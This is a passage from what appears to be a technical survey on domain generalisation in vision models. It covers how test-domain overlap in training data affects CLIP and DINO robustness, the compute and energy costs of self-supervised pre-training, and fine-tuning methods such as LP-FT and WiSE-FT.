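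They then made LAION as unlike the test sketches as ImageNet is. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image more similar to the sketch than that image was, using CLIP's image features to measure similarity. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million images, plus ImageNet.

The procedure deleted 8.3 million images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. That is about 30 points above the 14% that the ImageNet trend predicts. Deleting images close to any of six test sets removed 12.4 million and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch to 44.1%. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.9%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

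But deleting the images closest to a test sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training set. The researchers considered deleting the whole domain but decided against it, because this would require a classifier with near-perfect accuracy. It was also unclear which images belong to the domain, for example whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

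### Removing the whole domain

A year later, much the same group trained CLIP without renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*).

1. Label 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The criterion was texture: an image counts as natural if fine texture survives, and as a rendition if the texture is flat or simplified.
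2. Train several domain classifiers on 13,000 of these images, and choose the best one for natural images and the best one for renditions.
3. Raise each classifier's confidence threshold until 98% of the validation images it accepts are correct.
4. Run both over the 200 million images, and treat an image as ambiguous if they disagree.

The classifiers labelled 57 million images as natural and 16 million as renditions, and left out almost 64% of the collection as ambiguous. They also found at least 11 million renditions in the most heavily pruned training set from 2023, which probably explains why that pruning had done so little harm.

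They also cleaned the test sets, which contained images from the wrong domain. In samples of 1,000 images, about 10% of DomainNet's paintings were natural images and about 11% of its "real" images were renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests for CLIP models each trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
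| 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A model trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on them as one trained with them. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also falls much of the way towards that of networks trained on ImageNet. It still scores far above chance, so some of what it learned from photographs carries over to renditions.

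On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which test shifts between kinds of photograph, however, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as the other CLIP models. Training on varied web photographs therefore does seem to improve robustness to new photographs, and the contamination problem mainly concerns changes of style.

#### Limits of the domain classifier

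The natural-image classifier was right on 98% of the images it accepted in the validation set and 95% in a separate test sample. At those rates, between one and three million of the 57 million "natural" images would not be natural images. Any renditions among them would have inflated the model's performance on renditions, so these errors don't weaken the conclusion.

At the strict threshold, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions, so the training sets contain the clearest examples of each domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in these sets. A shortage of some classes among the natural images could have lowered the scores, but the effect is unlikely to be large because the model did as well as the others on natural tests. One person labelled all 19,000 images. When two more people relabelled 3,000 of them,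 the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

#### Larger datasets and other losses

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger training sets. They trained models on between 4 and 57 million images. At every size, the model trained without renditions had about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample on most rendition tests. If more photographs could eventually make up for the missing sketches, this ratio should have risen with training set size.

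For other losses and architectures, they rely on Fang and colleagues' earlier finding that SimCLR, CLIP and supervised training give similar effective robustness on the same images. The inference is reasonable, but they did not test it, since every CLIP model they trained used the same small vision transformer. Training a self-supervised model on their natural images would test it directly for this field.

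### When a style is missing or only partly covered

Removing every rendition is harsher than most real situations, in which a model has seen many styles but not the one it meets in use. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied this case with small CLIP models. They started from a captioned set of mostly natural images and added different combinations of DomainNet's five other styles, keeping the total size similar. They then tested the models on sketches of one group of classes, which the models had always seen as photographs.

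| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Four other styles | 30.1 |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of all classes, including those tested | 44.3 |

Training on paintings, clip art, infographics and quick drawings raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although the model was not trained on any DomainNet sketches. This is domain generalisation in the strict sense, and it suggests that the 17.8% in the previous experiment underestimates accuracy for a model whose training data lacks only one style. Accuracy is still 14 points below that of a model trained on sketches of the tested classes.

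Seeing some sketches slightly hurt performance. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, assuming that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches. They replaced these training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by almost nine points. They suggest that this ability to combine a known style with a known object also explains the 2023 pruning result, since that training set still contained millions of renditions of other things.

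Generalisation clearly failed for quick drawings, which consist of a few pen strokes. A model trained on all the styles recognised 50.7% of quick drawings from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% from the other classes. Removing style names from the captions brought the features of quick drawings closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the classes not seen as quick drawings fell to 0.7%. Kempf and colleagues also identified the neurons that contributed most to each prediction and found that quick drawings shared fewer of them with other styles. The network seems to have learned a largely separate way of recognising quick drawings, which didn't help with classes it had never seen in that style.

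Supervised classifiers also became more robust as Kempf and colleagues added styles, but CLIP stayed ahead of them. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions add no robustness of their own. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions explain the lead, citing *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), among others. That paper finds that more descriptive captions make CLIP's accuracy on a class depend less on how common the class was in training. An ordinary classifier gained much of the same benefit when it chose among a random subset of the classes at each training step. These results concern class imbalance and do not show that captions help with a change of domain.

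### Models trained on images alone

Image-only models reached this scale later. Meta's DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) combines DINO's student-teacher loss with a masked task, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden image patches. Meta trained it on 142 million images selected from 1.2 billion web images for their similarity to existing datasets such as ImageNet.

With linear probes trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the largest DINOv2 model scored 78.8% on ImageNet-R. Earlier self-supervised encoders trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes did much worse, with 34.4% for a masked autoencoder and 37.0% for DINO. Fine-tuning an encoder, instead of training a linear probe on it, tends to reduce effective robustness.

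Oquab and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with the largest OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. The two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.5% for DINOv2 and 86.2% for OpenCLIP), so the differences on shifted tests are roughly differences in effective robustness. DINOv2 was 12 points better on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, but nine points worse on the renditions of ImageNet-R and four points worse on ImageNet-Sketch. The training data may explain this pattern. DINOv2's web images were chosen for their resemblance to ImageNet, which probably favours photographs, while at least 8% of the images in LAION, OpenCLIP's training data, are renditions.

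The choice of images had a large effect on ImageNet-A. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on 142 million random web images scored 59.4%, and one trained on the selected images scored 73.9%. The gap on ImageNet itself was only 2.5 points. Training on ImageNet-22k, a larger ImageNet collection of 14 million images, gave 73.5% on ImageNet-A. Removing the 1,000 tested classes from that collection lowered the score only to 70.3%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having seen the same kinds of object.

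*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method up to 6.7 billion parameters and a main dataset of 1.7 billion images, drawn from 17 billion public Instagram images. The paper's comparison includes two successors of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, each trained on more than 40 billion image-caption pairs. It also includes Web-DINO, a model of similar size to DINOv3 trained on web images without careful selection, and Franca, which uses only open data. DINOv2's scores are slightly better in this comparison than in its own paper because the images are higher resolution.

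| Encoder | Captions in training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 | No | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 | No | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO | No | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
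| Franca | No | 84.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 |

DINOv3 is about one point behind the caption-trained models on renditions, and it beats SigLIP 2 on both sets of difficult photographs. It also has the lowest error on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions, at 19.6% against 22.7% for Perception Encoder. At this scale, training without captions no longer reduces robustness much.

Between DINOv2 and DINOv3, accuracy rose by 10 points on ImageNet-R but by only 1.1 on ImageNet. Model size alone doesn't explain this, since Web-DINO also has about seven billion parameters and scored 75.6% on ImageNet-R. The data and the training recipe both changed, and Siméoni and colleagues did not separate their effects on ImageNet-R. In a shorter experiment on data alone, training on their final mixture of images instead of raw Instagram images raised accuracy by 2.5 points on ObjectNet and 2.4 on ImageNet,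 so better data helped about equally on shifted and familiar photographs.

#### Have these models seen the test domains?

Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test and validation images of every benchmark they used. Like the 2023 check on CLIP, this removes copies of particular sketches but not sketches in general. Siméoni and colleagues describe using content moderation, clustering and retrieval to collect data for DINOv3, but mention no removal of test images. Their clustering is meant to cover all visual concepts on the web evenly, so DINOv3 probably saw many paintings and drawings.

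A score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is therefore closer to a measure of domain adaptation than of domain generalisation. The result is still an achievement, and it fits Shen and colleagues' theory about pre-training on both domains. CLIP's training captions often named the object in a drawing, whereas DINOv3 learned to link drawings to photographs from the images alone.

Contamination can also pass from one model to another. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) describes Proteus, a model trained to imitate DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, of which about 1% are renditions. The largest version scored 59.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and 73.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 59.4% and 74.6% for a DINOv2 model of the same size. Someone auditing Proteus's training images would find almost no sketches, although DINOv2 had learned from a far wider set.

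### Covering the target domain instead

Someone who needs software to recognise sketches has little reason to care whether it generalises from other images or was trained on millions of sketches. If a model can train on nearly every existing visual style, it may seldom have to handle an unseen one in practice, and collecting the right images may be a better use of effort than inventing methods for unseen domains.

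The experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues support this view more than their conclusion, that domain generalisation remains unsolved, might suggest. Swapping 13 million natural images for renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered it on natural images by less than one point. Training on the random sample of LAION, with an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, worked almost as well, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions. Their advice on proportions is unclear because the text recommends one rendition for every one to three natural images, while a figure caption reverses the ratio.

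Image-only methods make coverage even easier, because the added images need neither labels nor captions. Coverage does not always require a web-scale collection. For the tumour patches in WILDS 2.0, unlabelled slides from the target hospital were enough.

Covering the target domain with training data works less well when that domain is rare, private or new. Web images include few tissue slides or seven-channel satellite images, and no dataset contains slides from future scanners. The features of pathology models trained on very large slide collections still encode which hospital a slide came from. Partial coverage is also risky, as the quick drawings show.

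Broad coverage also makes the remaining failures harder to find, because the usual tests no longer contain unseen domains. To estimate accuracy on a new domain, a developer needs images that can't be in the encoder's training data, such as private records or pictures taken after that data was collected.

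## What does self-supervised training cost?

Self-supervised training needs no labels, but it can take a lot of computation, and the amount varies greatly between methods. Adding a jigsaw loss when fine-tuning a small network takes less than twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Training DINOv3 took 61,440 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

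### The cost formula

The arithmetic in a training run is roughly

cost ≈ N × E × V × F × 3

- N is the number of training images.
- E is the number of epochs, or passes over those images.
- V is the number of views of each image per epoch.
- F is the number of multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) that the network needs to process one view, called a forward pass.
- The 3 allows for learning. After the forward pass, a backward pass calculates how the loss depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's input. Each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

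A ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion multiply-adds to process a standard 224 by 224 pixel crop, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. The table compares a standard supervised run with a long contrastive one.

| | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 1,000 |
| Views per image | 1 | 2 |
| Views processed | 115 million | 2.56 billion |
| Multiply-adds | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |

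The contrastive run takes about 22 times as much computation, because (1,000 × 2)/(90 × 1) ≈ 22. A thousand epochs is realistic. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) trained SimCLR for that long on 16 TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors.

Shorter training runs often give most of the benefit. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced MoCo v3, increased training from 300 to 600 epochs. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points for a small vision transformer and by only 0.2 points for a medium-sized one. With 300 epochs and two views, self-supervised training takes about 7 times as much compute as supervised training, down from 22 times.

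Some methods, such as MoCo, BYOL and DINO, need more compute per image than the formula gives because they run a second, slowly changing encoder, which needs forward passes but no backward ones. If both views go through both encoders, each image takes the equivalent of 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 forward passes instead of 6.

Other methods add small crops to the two full-size views. A crop of 96 by 96 pixels has 18% of the pixels of a full-size one, so six of them should add the equivalent of about 1.1 views and raise compute by 55%. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), the SwAV paper, reports a similar increase in training time, from 4 hours 9 minutes for 100 epochs with two full-size crops to 6 hours 15 minutes with the six small ones added. But pixel count underestimates the training time for another SwAV setting, which uses two crops of 160 pixels and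 four of 96. These have 12% fewer pixels in total than two full-size crops, yet training took 16% longer, which may be due to preparing six crops instead of two.

The formula also underestimates the training time of small networks. In the MoCo v3 experiments, the largest transformer needed 9.5 times as much arithmetic per crop as the medium one and took 9.3 times as many TPU-hours. The smallest needed about a quarter of the medium one's arithmetic but took 57% of its TPU-hours, probably because it didn't keep the processors busy.

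For the largest models, F matters most. DINOv3 trained for a million steps of 4,096 images, or 4.1 billion images counting repeats, which is only about three times the 1.28 billion in a 1,000-epoch ImageNet run. A vision transformer needs roughly as many multiply-adds per image as its number of parameters times the number of image patches. For DINOv3, that is 6.7 billion × 256, or about 1.7 trillion per full-size crop, some 400 times as many as a ResNet-50 needs.

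### The cost of an extra puzzle

JiGen needs much less compute because its puzzles share the batch and the encoder with the labelled images. A step on 128 images takes about as much compute as an ERM step on 128 images, apart from one small extra output layer. However, only the intact images, 60% of the batch at β = 0.6, train the object head, so JiGen has to process 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as many images as ERM to show that head every labelled image once.

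Whether a whole JiGen run takes 1.7 times as much computation as ERM depends on what counts as an epoch. Carlucci and colleagues report training for 30 epochs but don't define the term in their training details. If the object head trains on every image in each epoch, JiGen needs two-thirds more computation than ERM. If an epoch instead draws each image once and then shuffles 40% of them, the two methods need the same computation, but JiGen's object head trains on only 18 epochs' worth of images instead of 30.

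Even on the interpretation that gives the higher count, a JiGen run on PACS processes at most about 415,000 images, compared with 2.56 billion views in the contrastive example. The count is this low partly because JiGen starts from weights already trained on ImageNet. If that pretraining took 90 epochs, it processed 115 million images, about 280 times as many as the JiGen run.

### Batch size and memory

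Contrastive methods benefit from large batches because the other images in the batch serve as negatives. A SimCLR batch of 4,096 images contains 8,192 views, so each anchor has 8,190 negatives, about 16 times as many as with a batch of 256. A larger batch is also more likely to contain images that are hard to distinguish from the anchor.

More is not always better, though. In the MoCo v3 experiments, a medium-sized transformer trained for 100 epochs had the following accuracy on ImageNet.

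| Images per batch | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 71.5 |
| about 2,000 | 72.6 |
| about 4,000 | 72.2 |
| about 6,000 | 69.7 |

*An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* attributes the initial rise to the extra negatives and the later fall to unstable training, in which the network repeatedly loses part of its progress and recovers. The final accuracy still looks respectable, so a developer might not notice the problem. This matters for domain generalisation, where many of the reported gains are smaller than the three points lost to instability here.

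The loss compares every view with every other, so a batch of 4,096 images, with two views each, needs a table of 8,192 × 8,192 similarities. At four bytes each, these 67 million entries take about 270 MB, which is little for a modern GPU. Most of the memory holds activations, the outputs of each layer for each view, which the network has to keep until the backward pass.

The SwAV paper reports a SimCLR run that spread 4,096 images over 64 Nvidia V100s, with each GPU using up to 8.6 GB of memory. That is about 550 GB in total, or 2,000 times the size of the table. Each GPU handled 128 views, so each view took up roughly 67 MB.

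Activations grow in proportion to the batch size, but the similarity table grows with the square of the batch size, so the table can become a problem for the largest models. According to Siméoni and colleagues, the largest Perception Encoder was trained on batches of 131,000 image-caption pairs. A full table for that batch would take about 69 GB, so in practice each GPU has to hold only part of it.

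With ordinary supervised training, a developer who runs out of memory can process the batch in pieces and add up the gradients, since the error on one image doesn't depend on the others. With a plain contrastive loss, this leaves each piece with fewer negatives. The straightforward solution is to use more GPUs that exchange features, although MoCo's queue and some newer methods avoid the need for them. Experiments that save compute by using small batches, such as those of Shi and colleagues, may therefore understate what contrastive methods can do.

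DINOv3 uses no negatives of this kind, but it still needed 256 GPUs for a batch of 4,096 images, or 16 images per GPU. It needed that many because it cut ten crops from every image and ran a very large network.

### What published runs took

The table covers the final training run for several models. CAPI, from *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), trains a network to predict features of hidden image patches. MetaCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, so it trains on captions too. The figures for MetaCLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 come from Siméoni and colleagues, and those for SimCLR and SwAV come from the SwAV paper. Rows from before 2025 are historical, since both the hardware and the methods have changed.

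| Run | Year | Processor time | Energy (MWh) | Carbon (tonnes CO₂e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50, 1,000 epochs | 2020 | 2,560 V100-hours | – | – |
| SwAV, ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 2020 | 400 V100-hours | – | – |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B, 300 epochs | 2021 | 1,600 TPU-hours | – | – |
| MoCo v3, ViT-H, 300 epochs | 2021 | 15,000 TPU-hours | – | – |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 2023 | 22,016 A100-hours | 9.7 | 3.7 |
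| MetaCLIP, ViT-G | 2024 | 368,640 A100-hours | 160 | 62 |
| CAPI, ViT-L | 2025 | 5,763 A100-hours | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 2025 | 61,440 H100-hours | 47 | 18 |

Hours on different processors are not comparable. In the MoCo v3 experiments, training the medium-sized transformer for 100 epochs took about 540 TPU-hours, or about 3,070 GPU-hours on a system of 128 GPUs. The arithmetic was the same, and the difference came from the chips and the software.

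The compute needed also depends heavily on the method. SwAV was more accurate on ImageNet after 6 hours of training than SimCLR was after 40 hours, both on 64 GPUs. An estimate based on SimCLR alone would therefore overstate how much compute self-supervised training needs.

Training with captions used the most energy of the options here. MetaCLIP used 17 times as much as DINOv2 and more than three times as much as DINOv3, though the comparison is rough because the models differ in size, data and accuracy. Oquab and colleagues recommend self-supervised training to anyone who needs only image features, and training with text to those who will also use the text encoder.

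A model for a narrower domain can take less compute to train. Meta also trained a DINOv3 on satellite images, with the same network and nearly the same settings, but with 100,000 initial steps instead of a million. If each step took as long as before, this stage needed about 6,000 H100-hours. The satellite model estimated tree heights in São Paulo, which its labelled data didn't cover, with an average error of 5.5 metres, against 5.9 for the web-trained model. On six land-classification tasks, the web model was slightly better (81.6% against 81.1% on average). An existing general encoder may be good enough for some satellite work, but measuring heights from above seems to benefit from specialised training.

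#### How reliable the energy figures are

Most of these figures are estimates. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues assumed that every H100 drew its full rated power of 700 watts. They then added 10% for the data centre's other equipment and multiplied by the average carbon intensity of US electricity:

61,440 hours × 0.7 kW × 1.1 ≈ 47,000 kWh

47,000 kWh × 0.385 kg per kWh ≈ 18 tonnes

GPUs often draw less than their rated power. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapted public encoders to recognise British wildlife, measured averages of 167 to 262 watts on a card rated at 300. The electricity supply affects emissions even more. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) puts the carbon intensity of electricity at about 0.1 kg per kWh where hydropower dominates and above 0.6 where coal does, so the same DINOv3 run could have emitted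 from about 5 to 28 tonnes.

The estimates also leave out hardware manufacturing. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) calculated that manufacturing accounted for 20% of the carbon footprint of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. If the share were similar for vision models, the published figures would be about a fifth too low.

### The runs before the final one

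Developers rarely get a good model on the first try. Three projects published the cost of both their final run and all their runs combined.

| Project | One final run (GPU-hours) | Whole project (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 22,016 (A100) | about 4.8 million | about 220 |
| CAPI | 5,763 (A100) | 3.75 million (A100) | about 650 |
| DINOv3 | 61,440 (H100) | about 9 million | about 150 |

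The projects used some of the extra computation to train smaller models and test design choices, but the final run is less than 1% of the total in every case. The whole DINOv3 project emitted an estimated 2,600 tonnes of CO₂e, compared with 18 tonnes for the final run.

Tuning self-supervised training also takes extra computation. In supervised training, accuracy on held-back labelled images shows when to stop. Ericsson and colleagues point out that pretext tasks have no such simple signal, because a lower pretext loss doesn't guarantee better features. Developers therefore have to test the features on other tasks during training. DINOv3's developers kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up, so they could continue training for as long as the results on such tasks improved.

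Evaluating the learned features also takes time. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) reports about 2.5 days of pre-training on eight V100s, followed by about 1.5 days of linear evaluation. A nearest-neighbour test of the same features took 40 minutes.

#### Benchmark studies

Comparing methods multiplies the compute again, because each method needs its own search for settings and several repeats. DomainBed's protocol of 20 settings and three repetitions requires 60 training runs per method for each left-out domain, or 240 for the four domains of PACS. These are short fine-tuning runs, so the total is manageable. Self-supervised pre-training on the training domains would add much more. A strict test of domain generalisation has to exclude the target domain from pre-training too, so a benchmark with four domains needs four separately pre-trained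 encoders per setting, or twelve if pre-training is repeated three times.

Sagawa and colleagues had to limit their search in WILDS 2.0 for this reason. SwAV's pre-training took about three days on four GPUs for each dataset, or 288 GPU-hours, while most other methods needed less than a day on one GPU. They tried ten random settings for each method on each dataset, but to save computation they left SwAV's pre-training at its default settings and tuned only the fine-tuning. Trying ten pre-training settings on each of the four datasets where they used SwAV would have taken about 11,500 GPU-hours, more than the 7,000 V100-hours of the entire study.

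SwAV's large gain on tumour patches is more impressive because it came without this tuning. Its failures on camera traps and poverty mapping are harder to interpret, because better settings might have helped. Sagawa and colleagues also gave most methods that used unlabelled data about twice as much computation as ERM, and SwAV used far more than that.

Studies that only evaluate existing encoders can also use a lot of compute. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), which compared pre-trained networks on a range of vision tasks, used 127,000 A100-hours, almost six times as many as DINOv2's final run.

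At the other extreme, *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) trained small SimCLR models that took about three minutes each on an Nvidia B200. Varying the noise in the data, the length of the sequences and the source of the negatives brought the total to about 17,500 runs and 900 GPU-hours. Experiments this small are useful for understanding why a contrastive loss favours some features over others, but their results may not carry over to large models.

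#### Collecting and storing the images

Selecting unlabelled images also takes compute. To choose DINOv3's 1.7 billion main training images from a pool of 17 billion, its developers ran the whole pool through DINOv2 and clustered the features at five levels of detail. This required at least 17 billion forward passes before training began, about four times the number of images that the final run processed. Each pass took much less compute than a DINOv3 training step because it used a smaller network and needed no backward pass.

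Storage also costs money. If each image is assumed to take up 100 kilobytes, the selected images would need about 170 terabytes and the original pool about 1.7 petabytes. Medical and scientific datasets have far fewer images, but each file can be much larger, and access to patient data adds costs that GPU-hours don't include.

### Who can afford it

A run like DINOv3's needs 256 H100s for ten days. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $120,000, which a well-funded university group might be able to pay. The whole DINOv3 project would cost about $18 million at the same price, which few groups outside large companies could pay. A public supercomputer is one alternative. *LAION-5B* (2022) reproduced several sizes of CLIP on JUWELS Booster, a research machine in Germany, using 128 to 400 A100s at a time.

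Many laboratories can manage smaller runs. CAPI's final run took 32 A100s for at most 180 hours, and SwAV's runs on WILDS needed only four V100s for three days. A group with a single GPU may have to train for fewer epochs on larger datasets. *Self-supervised contrastive learning of radio data* (2024) trained SimCLR on images from radio telescopes, using one GPU per machine. One epoch on a larger dataset took about 6.7 hours on the faster machines and 12.5 hours on the slowest. To save computation, the researchers trained for 500 epochs on their smaller datasets but only 100 on the larger ones. At the faster speed, 100 epochs takes about 28 days, and 500 would have taken more than four months.

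Cutting the number of epochs like this can distort comparisons, because a model trained on more images may also have made fewer passes over them. If it does worse on a new domain, the cause could be the data, the method or the shorter training.

### Do papers report their computation?

Developers report training compute inconsistently. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* searched Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. It found GPU-hours for 131 models (15%) and could estimate them for another 103, for a total of 26%. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* checked ten releases on Hugging Face. It found GPU-hours for four of the five base models but for none of the five derivatives, which are models adapted from a base model.

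These audits cover AI models in general, not papers on OOD generalisation, but most domain-generalisation methods produce derivatives in this sense because they fine-tune a network that someone else pre-trained. Among the studies of OOD generalisation, Sagawa and colleagues are unusually thorough. They name their GPUs and report the total hours and the typical time per method. The JiGen paper's implementation details are more typical of method papers, listing the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate, but no processor or training time. A reader can still put these settings into the cost formula if the paper also gives the number of views and defines an epoch.

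Even a careful report of compute and energy use may cover only the last stage of training. *Standing on Open Shoulders* reports that one experiment, 12 training runs on different amounts of data, took 5.9 GPU-hours and 1.35 kWh in total. It states that these figures exclude pre-training, which the encoder's developers had already done.

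## Can the benefit be had without paying for a full pre-training run?

A developer who downloads DINOv3 does not have to repeat its final training run, which took 61,440 GPU-hours. The way to use such an encoder that takes the least compute is to freeze it, run each labelled image through it once, store the features and train a linear classifier on them. For 100,000 images and an encoder with 300 million parameters, computing the features takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds, roughly half a percent of the number needed to train a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

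*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on features from this size of DINOv3 averaged 95.4% on PACS. The two smaller versions averaged 91.7% and 91.3%, above the 89.1% that DCCL reached by fine-tuning a ResNet-50. However, DINOv3 was trained on billions of web images, so PACS is hardly an unseen domain for it.

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the gains of several recent domain-generalisation methods shrink to almost nothing, or become losses, when the encoder is already strong. Its examples are MIRO on a Swin transformer and RISE on DINOv2.

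### How fine-tuning can damage good features

A frozen encoder can't adapt to the task, so most developers fine-tune it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning with training a linear probe on a frozen encoder, using CLIP and MoCo encoders and ten distribution shifts. It also tested LP-FT, which trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

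| Method | Familiar data, average (%) | Shifted data, average (%) | Trained on sketches, tested on other DomainNet styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |

Fine-tuning was better than probing on in-distribution data but seven points worse on shifted data. Most of that gap came from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven shifts, probing was only about one point better on average, and it was worse on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two that most closely resemble the original data.

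In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the damage comes from the head and the encoder changing together. The theory holds even for infinitely small training steps, so it differs from the common explanation that an untrained head sends large early gradients into the encoder.

Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and the pre-trained encoder computes that sum. The head multiplies the encoder's output by one number, v, which should be 1. In all the training data, x₂ is 0.

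- A linear probe changes only v. It finds v = 1 and is right on every input.
- Fine-tuning can also change the encoder, which computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with both weights starting at 1. The training data give no information about b₂, so it stays at 1. If v starts at 0, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, which happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27.

The fine-tuned network fits the training data perfectly, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. The encoder also changed to fit the training inputs, so the head's weight v stopped growing before it reached the value that other inputs needed. Stopping training earlier doesn't help, because v is even smaller then. Starting from the probe's v = 1 does help, because the training error is already zero and fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged.

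For linear networks with two layers, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fine-tuned model's squared error, L:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

- φ measures how far the starting head is from the right one.
- ε is the error in the pre-trained features, and k is their number.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions the encoder uses and the directions missing from the training data.
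- w is the true relationship between input and output.
- σ measures how much the new data vary in the direction where they vary least.

The bound grows with φ, so a better starting head helps. It guarantees harm only when ε is small, so fine-tuning may still work better when the features are poor. In the experiments, fine-tuning could beat probing on shifted data when the encoder came from MoCo's weaker first version. The same reasoning may explain why Yu and colleagues found fine-tuning better than probing for MoCo-v2 on Office-Home.

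Two further tests support the explanation. When Kumar and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at its best point on the shifted test data, it reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for a probe chosen in the same way. On Living-17, fine-tuning also moved the features of familiar images further than those of shifted images, and LP-FT moved both about 20 times less. Probing first adds almost no computation. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues ran each of the two stages for half the usual number of epochs, and the total computation matched plain fine-tuning.

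### Averaging the weights

Another remedy works after fine-tuning has finished. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the network's weights from before and after:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ are the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is usually 0.5. The method, WiSE-FT, produces a single ordinary network, so it adds no computation to training or prediction. The table shows results for a large CLIP model, with accuracy averaged over five shifted versions of ImageNet.

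| Version of the model | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, classifying by text prompts | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Linear classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of original and fully fine-tuned | 86.8 | 76.9 |

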